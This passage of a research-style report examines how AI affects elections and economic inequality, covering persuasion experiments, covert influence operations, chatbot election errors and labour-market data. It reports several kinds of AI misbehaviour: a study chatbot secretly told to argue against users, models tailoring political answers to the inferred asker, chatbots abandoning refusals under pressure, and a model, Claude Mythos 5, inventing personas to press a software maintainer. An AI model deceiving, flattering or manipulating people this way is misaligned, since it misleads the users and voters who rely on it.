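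Facts also seem to matter less for action than for opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Arguing from facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, and the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Much of the effect came from people who already supported the cause.

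Studies more consistently find that psychological targeting adds little, with one apparent exception. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had personal details about its opponent. But AI now beats human debaters even without such details, so a win over humans is weak evidence that the details help. The same review notes that other large studies found little benefit from targeting.

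### From paid experiments to public life

Nearly all these participants were paid to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with the features of ordinary commercial ones, recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to use it regularly.

After four weeks, the researchers secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

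The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary). Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. This smaller effect amounts to about 1 percentage point of support for the policy, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

The chatbot rarely had occasion to mention basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did receive a persuasive message, so the rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the small effect. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

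The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes but often measured the effect of the hidden persuasion weeks later. Among people whose chatbot had an opportunity to persuade them in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was 0.099. That group was not random, but the figure is consistent with other studies in which effects faded over time. A determined company could also train a model to persuade, which this experiment did not try. The company would risk losing customers, since even these mild attempts made users rate the chatbot as more biased and say they were less keen to continue using it.

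The number of voters an AI reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. If 5% of voters have a conversation that shifts their support by 10 percentage points, and a third of the effect lasts until election day, the result moves by less than 0.2 points, enough to decide only a very close race. If both sides do this equally well, the effects cancel out, but they would not if one side had better models or if the company behind a popular assistant favoured a candidate.

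A change in someone's stated opinion may not change their vote. Signing a petition is closer to political action, but it takes less effort than voting and does not require choosing between rivals. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will significantly shape election results in the near future and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

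### People who ask for advice

Nobody needs to pay people to consult an assistant they already use. Survey estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Campaigns are also experimenting with AI that texts voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports, so some conversations will reach people who did not seek them.

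In late September 2026, 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting had passed 5% by Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to want help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

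These percentages understate how many people AI reaches, because they count conversations rather than people. If every user had 100 conversations before an election and one was about voting, the share would be 1%, even though every user had discussed voting with the assistant. The effect of advice given on the day of the vote also has no time to fade, and people choosing between unfamiliar judges may have no firm opinion to defend. These are the strongest reasons to doubt that the small effect on opinions about basic income applies everywhere. But most of these users wanted information, and no one had told the assistant to persuade them, so the risk in such conversations comes mainly from errors and any slant in the answers.

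### Political lean that nobody intended

A model can favour one side because of its training data or the preferences of the people who rated its answers, without anyone intending it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people judged answers to 200 political prompts. For every model except Grok, liberals on average approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most models leaned conservative.

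Questionnaires give a similar result. All six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) leaned left on three tests, but their answers shifted a lot when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. Part of the measured lean may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to please whoever appears to be asking.

Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions on their real accounts, with memory of past chats switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant was in what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

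A model that leans the same way with everyone could shift an election, because it pushes all its users in the same direction. If it instead leans towards each user's own side, it would mostly leave people more confident in what they already believe. These studies measured the models' answers, not how those answers affect opinion. The basic-income experiment suggests the effect may be small when the slant is mild.

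### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Persuasion is not harmful in itself. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democracy depends on it, provided people can consider reliable information about many positions. AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than open conversation had in their own study.

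Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. Lying is the clearest case, but a chatbot can also mislead with true statements by leaving out the best arguments on the other side, or it can hide its purpose. The basic-income chatbot hid its instructions, although its users knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. A commercial assistant that did the same without warning would be manipulative even if every sentence was true. An honest mistake may do just as much damage, but it isn't manipulation, and the remedy is better accuracy.

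The size of an opinion change does not show whether people were persuaded by sound arguments or deceived, since either could move opinion by 10 points. *DeliberationBench* (2026) instead compares the opinion changes that AI causes with those in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue with balanced information. A match is reassuring but not conclusive, because a chatbot could lead people to the same view with false claims.

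Outsiders could check for hidden persuasion directly by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly, since the persuasion has to appear somewhere in its answers. Personalisation makes this harder, because an auditor with a new account may not see the answers a long-standing user gets.

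## Has AI manipulated democratic politics in practice?

Campaigns and foreign operatives now use AI routinely, but nobody has shown that it decided a national election. It could have decided a very close one without being detected, because the shift needed would be too small to see in the results.

### From the 2024 forecasts to the 2026 midterms

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recounts. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world that year and judged that half were not meant to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to make without AI. The collection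 includes only fakes that somebody noticed, so it can't rule out more convincing ones that went unnoticed.

Influence operations, which are coordinated and usually concealed attempts to change what a public believes or does, also gained little from AI at first. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the operations it had caught. One of these, an Israeli operation, had aimed some of its activity at India's elections. According to KQED, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said AI helped such groups write more and translate better, but did not help them reach people in a credible way.

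Platforms can help influence campaigns reach a large audience. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the little-known Călin Georgescu had won. Declassified intelligence documents described paid influencers and thousands of coordinated accounts promoting Georgescu on TikTok, whose recommendation algorithm spread the videos much further. The same campaign could have worked with videos made without AI.

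By 2026 American campaigns were using AI openly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The ratio is so large mainly because the implied 2024 total is small, at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. The totals depend on what counts as an AI ad. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) includes ads that AI only "enhanced" as well as those it generated.

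Many of these ads were too absurd to fool anyone. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes one from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for senator in Texas, in which the Democrat James Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders. An ad in Ohio showed an AI-generated Sherrod Brown arriving uninvited at a birthday party and eating the leftover cake. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI. That figure does not separate realistic fakes from cartoonish ones, although a missing label matters much more on a realistic fake.

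*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and that Republicans lost heavily. These results alone cannot show that the ads had no effect. Republicans ran most of the ads but could have lost for many reasons, and Talarico might have won by more without the ads. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

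### The operations OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. Both operations relied on people or organisations that looked independent.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local researchers, who wrote much of what it published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.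 Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

One case in Peru involved little more than an email. The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

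The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

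OpenAI rated both operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a story spreads, not whether people believe it or vote differently because of it. The Russian operation got a 5, which means that prominent people repeated its story. This is the highest rating OpenAI has given to any operation it has disrupted. The Iranian articles got a 4, which means that their story reached established media, and the comments got a 2.

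AI played a modest part in these operations. OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and newspapers and a politician spread the Lima story. AI probably mattered more to the Iranians, who needed long English articles that an editor would accept.

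### What takedown reports miss and exaggerate

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. That count includes only operations it caught on its own service, so it leaves out operators who run open-weight models on their own computers. The most successful operations may be those that nobody finds. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that some of the Russian campaigns had already circulated without anyone attributing them to Russia. Even when a company catches someone drafting an article, it still has to work out where the article appeared and who read it.

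The reports can also make operators look more effective and determined than they were. OpenAI warns that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with. People who report to a boss or a client have good reason to claim undue credit, and an ambitious plan for Bolivia may be partly a sales pitch. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a firm for hire, whose staff may have cared more about being paid per article than about the war.

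A company that reports manipulation of a debate may also have an interest in that debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI depends on such data centres. The fake accounts were deceptive whatever they said, but many Americans sincerely make the same complaint, and it does not become false or foreign because foreign accounts repeat it.

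### Wrong answers about how to vote

Far more voters come across AI through ordinary chatbots. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Pew figures in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) imply that about the same share use chatbots to search for any information. The AP-NORC figure probably includes many people who only planned to use AI, because otherwise almost everyone who searches with a chatbot would also have to ask it about politics.

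The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how well seven chatbots and AI search tools answer election questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, the share of wrong or outdated answers ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude.

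Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Nobody designed these mistakes to change the result, so they are not manipulation. If a fifth of voters each asked one question about voting logistics, then at a rate of 5.9%, about 1.2% of all voters would get an answer that could mislead them. Some would learn the right date elsewhere, and the rest would come from both parties, so some people would lose their votes but the margin would not move much. It would move more if one party's supporters relied on chatbots far more than the other's.

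When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, all five refused at first, but four listed candidates after a reporter said the user was in a hurry or pressed them again. The lists matched the user's stated views, so this was closer to matching voters with candidates than to propaganda, although voters might still rely on the lists too much.

Chatbots may still be better than what voters would otherwise use. In a separate test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Yamil Velez, who led the eight-week persuasion experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers in early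 2024 judged about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate. That test used different questions and graders, so the drop from about half to 14% does not measure the improvement.

### How many votes could a campaign move?

Suppose a covert campaign reaches 10% of voters, 3% of them switch candidates, and half of those switches last until election day. Then 0.15% of all voters change sides (0.10 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0015). Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 0.3 percentage points.

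That would have reversed the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush's 537-vote win gave him the presidency. It would also have reversed Georgia in 2020, which Joe Biden won by 0.24 points, though he would still have become president without it. It would have been slightly too small to reverse Arizona that year, where Biden won by 0.31 points. Most national elections are not nearly this close, though in a large country a few legislative and local races usually are.

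These inputs are invented, and 3% is probably too high for people who see a post or headline for a few seconds. If the campaign reached only 1% of voters, the shift would be 0.03 points. It would also shrink if some people reacted against the message. If 60% of the lasting switches went toward the campaign's side and 40% went against it, a 0.3-point shift would fall to 0.06 points.

Opinion polls often miss the final margin by several points, so nobody could detect a 0.3-point shift by comparing polls with results. AI may therefore have had no effect, or an effect large enough to decide the result in Georgia. The lack of a proven effect is still evidence against claims that AI has moved elections by five or ten points.

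### Slower damage to institutions

AI could also weaken democratic institutions without changing an election result. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) divides the risks to democracy into seven categories. The paper is conceptual and has no original data, so the table pairs each category with evidence from other sources.

| Risk to democracy | Is there data? |
|---|---|
| Exclusion of communities | Some. Chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, against 14% in English (Gardner) |
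| Surveillance that discourages dissent | Examples from China, but no measure of what AI adds |
| Electoral misinformation | Yes on ads and chatbot errors, no on votes |
| Deliberate manipulation | Yes on persuasion and exposed operations, no on election results |
| Loss of participation and human agency | Surveys of AI use, but no measured loss |
| Concentration of power | Mostly argument |
| Fragility of the whole system | Scenarios only |

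Fragility, the category with the least data, is the closest to systemic risk in the broad sense. Four more specific harms fall under these categories.

Swarms are groups of AI personas that pose as separate people, talk to one another and adapt to replies, so that a fringe view seems popular. Older bots were easy to find because they often posted identical text. Claude Mythos 5 showed that AI can do this on a small scale when it invented people to press a software maintainer. There is no good public evidence that a swarm has changed opinion in an election, and the Iranian comments show that posting in bulk does not guarantee readers.

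Officials can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In experiments, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, found that American politicians could win back some support by calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, but that this mostly failed when the scandal was on video. They ran the experiments before realistic AI video was common, so dismissing video as fake may work better now. Voters can't rely on chatbots to tell them what is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

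In 2017, before modern chatbots existed, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments in a public consultation on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one student had sent 7.7 million of those using ordinary software. AI can make every comment different, so officials can't catch the fakes by looking for repeated text. Fake comments do less damage if officials check who sent them, or weigh the arguments instead of counting comments.

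A loss of shared facts is the hardest of these harms to measure. The slight partisan lean in ChatGPT's answers does not show what its users believe, and partisan television and social media feeds were dividing audiences long before chatbots. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would have to ask the same people factual questions, such as who won the last election, over several years and record where they got their answers.

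## Does AI widen economic inequality?

AI may already be making it harder for young people to start office careers, but nobody has shown that it has widened inequality across a whole country. It could affect the gaps between workers, between workers and the owners of capital, and between countries, and it could narrow one while widening another. The best data are on workers, and even there economists disagree about how much of what they see comes from AI.

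### The task-based model of automation

Much of this research draws on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper. An accountant, for example, might enter invoices, check them and advise clients. If software takes over entering invoices, the accountant's job changes but does not disappear.

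Automation then has up to three effects on workers:

- Displacement: capital does tasks that people used to do, so workers receive a smaller part of what the economy earns.
- Productivity: production gets cheaper and output grows, so firms need more people for the tasks that remain.
- New tasks: people take on work that did not exist before, such as checking what the software produces.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Displacement lowers it and new tasks raise it. The productivity effect raises total income but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change the labour share. Total wages are total income multiplied by the labour share, so they can fall while the economy grows.

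Suppose automation raises output from 100 to 108 and cuts the labour share from 60% to 55%. The last column of the table shows the case where new tasks then raise the share to 57%.

| | Before | After automation | With some new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 108 | 108 |
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Total wages | 60 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Capital income | 40 | 48.6 | 46.4 |

After automation, total wages fall by 1% even though the economy is 8% larger, while capital income rises by 21.5%. Output would have to reach about 109.1 for total wages to stay at 60. With the new tasks, both workers and capital owners gain.

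A very productive technology can therefore be better for workers than a mediocre one that replaces just as many of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so" technologies. Self-service checkouts are a common example, because they replace cashiers but leave much of the work to the customer.

New tasks have created many jobs in the past. The United Nations panel notes that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 did not exist in 1945. But that change took over 70 years, and the people who lost the old jobs did not necessarily get the new ones.

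### Workers in the same job

Within a job, AI has often helped the weakest performers most. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by Stanford University economists, describes a large call centre that gave its staff an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% on average and by 30% among novices and less skilled workers. The most skilled workers got no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. If a novice solved two problems an hour and an expert three, a 30% gain for the novice would close more than half the gap.

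In another experiment, programmers with an AI coding tool finished their tasks 56% faster, and most of the gain went to the less experienced. But in an experiment in Kenya, less skilled entrepreneurs who had an AI assistant earned lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses. Stronger entrepreneurs picked out the suggestions that suited theirs. AI seems to reduce performance gaps when the task is narrow and the assistant's advice is usually right, but not when users have to judge the advice themselves.

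Workers who perform better with AI don't necessarily earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development, accounting and teaching, and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in earnings between chatbot users and similar non-users. Two years after ChatGPT launched, the average effect was close to zero, and the data ruled out anything larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily and said they had become much more productive.

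Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, rising to 17% where the employer promoted chatbot use. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for its use, as expected under the task-based model. Among chatbot users who changed occupation, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than among other workers. These users were too few to affect the average, and they might have done well without a chatbot.

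### Fewer openings for young workers

Novices can benefit from an AI assistant at work only if they are hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Among people aged 22–25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen behind employment in other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

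The gap has widened since. It was 15% in the data to July 2025 and 19% by June 2026, according to an update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. (A figure of 16% from their November 2025 version comes from a different calculation, which allows for changes at individual firms.)

The 19% is a gap relative to other occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 exposed jobs in 2022 there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if they had grown like the others. Nearly half of the gap is therefore growth elsewhere. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they dismissed more.

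The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is consistent with AI displacing workers when it automates their tasks and making them more productive when it assists them, but the researchers describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

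Broader statistics show less effect on employment. SIEPR's economists find that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth. They also cite the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, which in October 2025 found fairly stable employment in highly exposed occupations. These results do not contradict the payroll study, because employment can change among the youngest workers without much effect on the figures for all ages.

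In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly government household survey to follow graduates aged 22–25 through the summer of 2026. A new class was looking for work then, and AI was more widespread in offices than ever before. Unemployment among these graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching.

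Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a restaurant instead lowers employment in exposed occupations but does not count as unemployed. Young people could therefore lose a lot of earnings and training without a rise in measured unemployment.

The Danish study is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is replacing beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Employment, hiring and departures there followed the same course as elsewhere, including for young workers. If chatbots were doing junior employees' work, the decline should have been steepest at these workplaces.

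The comparison misses effects that AI has on all firms, whether or not they use it. If clients put their questions to a chatbot instead of a law firm, for example, every law firm needs fewer junior lawyers. The data also end in December 2024, when AI systems were much less capable of finishing long tasks alone. American evidence on firms is mixed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite one study that found slower junior hiring at firms adopting AI and another that linked an AI coding tool to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

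### Interest rates and other explanations

Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation for the decline in AI-exposed jobs. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding, and many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive, but it describes two studies that date the decline to 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In one of them, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that the timing of a fall in job advertisements fits the rise in interest rates better.

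ChatGPT cannot have caused a decline that began before it existed, although it may have prolonged one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap between exposed young workers and others kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and remote work. By November 2022, exposed young workers were only roughly back to their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall was more than the end of a hiring boom.

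They also caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for overall changes in each firm's hiring depend more on the researchers' choices than they did before. SIEPR's economists point out that with some of these adjustments, the decline among young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024.

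Meng and Chen tested whether the pattern is new. Using government records from 21 states, they measured how employment of people aged 22–24 in exposed industries changed relative to older workers and other industries. This relative employment fell by about 16% in the recent period, compared with about 15% in the downturn that began in 2001 and 18% in the one that began in 2008, before generative AI existed. Employment of young workers in these industries evidently falls more in downturns, whatever the cause.

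But in both earlier downturns, exposed industries also shed older workers, which they have not clearly done this time. The recent gap is also larger than usual for a period without a recession. However, the gap is about 12% in a household survey and shrinks to 2% when the data are weighted differently. AI is a plausible cause of the widening since 2024 but a poor explanation for the drop in 2022. How much of the 19% is due to AI remains unknown.

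### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

The American job market was weak in November 2026 but not collapsing. Gould's *A weakening labor market*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs overall and that the average gain over three months was only 47,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force.

White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work. The report estimates a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, assuming that growth would otherwise have continued at its 2005–19 pace. The researchers say AI may not explain all of the shortfall, and name interest rates and pandemic over-hiring as other possible causes.

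Layoff announcements receive more attention. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 75,321 job cuts that US employers announced in November, 71% more than in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiles the figures, also records employers' reasons. Employers attributed 20,992 of November's cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. That implies a share of about 5% in 2025.

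Total announced job cuts fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510. More than half of the fall came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025, so it is not good evidence that AI is harmless. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

The AI figures are weak evidence because they rely on the reasons companies give for layoffs. As the Brookings review points out, an executive looks better blaming a layoff on AI than admitting to having hired too many people. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI equipment, even if no AI system could do those workers' jobs. Other announcements are plans for cuts that are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

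The reasons companies give for layoffs can also understate AI's effect, since a firm that quietly stops recruiting makes no announcement. The companies citing AI now also include consumer-goods makers and insurers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Companies have less reason to impress investors when they answer a confidential survey. In US Census Bureau data that SIEPR's economists cite, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

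### Wages, profits and ownership

There is little evidence that AI has already moved income from workers to owners of capital. The United Nations panel warns that wealth could shift from labour to capital if countries fail to invest in skills and labour-market institutions. American workers' share of income had been declining for about two decades before ChatGPT was released. Economists have attributed this decline to automation, import competition, the market power of large firms and changes in measurement. A low labour share in 2025 or 2026 would therefore not show that AI was responsible.

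The Danish study comes close to a direct test. It found that total spending on wages at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change compared with other workplaces. But the researchers' data on company finances end in 2022, so they could not see whether profits rose. If profits did rise, the labour share at those firms fell even without a cut in total wages.

How much such a shift would widen inequality between households depends on who owns the capital. In the earlier example, wages slip from 60 to 59.4 and capital income rises from 40 to 48.6. If the richest tenth of households receive 30% of all wages and own 80% of the capital, their share of total income rises from 50% to 52.5%. The combined income of everyone else also rises slightly, from 50 to 51.3, because their capital income rises by more than their wages fall. If the richest tenth owned only 10% of the capital, their share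 would fall from 22% to 21%.

Ownership of AI appears to be closer to the first case. The United Nations panel calls AI development and the wealth it creates "highly concentrated". Wealth can also change before income does, since a share price reflects the profits investors expect. Owners of AI companies can become much richer while wages and profits elsewhere have hardly changed, and can lose those gains if the expected profits never come.

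Some of the owners are also employees. The payroll study found little change in base pay, but base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so the study would miss the gains of an engineer who got rich from stock in an AI company.

### Rich and poor countries

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to estimates the United Nations panel cites. The panel adds that American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the top general-purpose models, and that only a few countries supply what chipmakers need to produce AI chips.

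These figures show who can build frontier AI. Far more people can use it. A student in Nairobi, for example, can use a model that runs in Virginia. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, but the panel reports that use lags far behind in the global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

If AI use spreads across countries but ownership doesn't, a country could produce more and still become poorer. In the example, output rises from 100 to 108. If foreign owners collect all 8.6 in additional capital income, residents are left with 99.4, slightly less than before. They might still benefit in ways that income doesn't measure. For instance, health workers in some poor areas already use AI tools in local languages to provide better care.

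Access to AI may not help much on its own. The panel stresses that countries also need data, skills and working institutions to turn access into useful results, and the Kenyan experiment shows how the same assistant can help one user and harm another. Poorer countries also have fewer of the office jobs that AI affects most, which limits what they can lose or gain. The figures on computing power and use measure unequal starting positions, but they do not show that AI has already widened the income gap between rich and poor countries.

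### How far apart the forecasts are

Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two forecasts from 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 0.7% over ten years.

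Amodei is not an economist, and his company sells AI. But economists also disagree widely. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI, once widely adopted, could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. That is roughly twenty times Acemoglu's estimate, although the two use different measures and are not strictly comparable.

The data so far fit the forecasts of slow change better. According to Brookings, the mix of occupations in the United States has changed over the past three years about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This is only mildly reassuring, because computers did not produce clear economic gains until the late 1990s.

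AI could widen inequality even if it adds little to growth. If it raises output by only 0.7%, a fall in the labour share from 60% to just under 59.6% is enough to reduce total wages.

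## Is inequality a risk that AI rules should address?

Inequality is a systemic risk, in the sense used here, only if the harm spreads beyond the people who lose income. That could happen if people who earn less also lose influence over their governments. The evidence for this is mixed, and rules on AI models are a poor way to narrow income gaps. They are better suited to addressing a related danger, that control of the best models could free a few firms or officials from the checks that normally restrain them.

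### Fairness, stability and democracy

People who want AI policy to address inequality may be worried about fairness, economic stability or democracy. People often treat these worries as one, but each requires different evidence and remedies.

| Worry | Evidence that would support action | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Who gains and who loses, plus a moral judgement about what people deserve | Taxes and benefits, training, labour law |
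| Economic stability | Wages and consumer spending falling fast enough to cause defaults or a recession | Unemployment insurance, government spending, a tax base less dependent on wages |
| Democracy | Rich people or AI companies getting policies that most voters oppose, or evading courts and regulators | Limits on political money, competition policy, outside checks on how companies and officials use AI |

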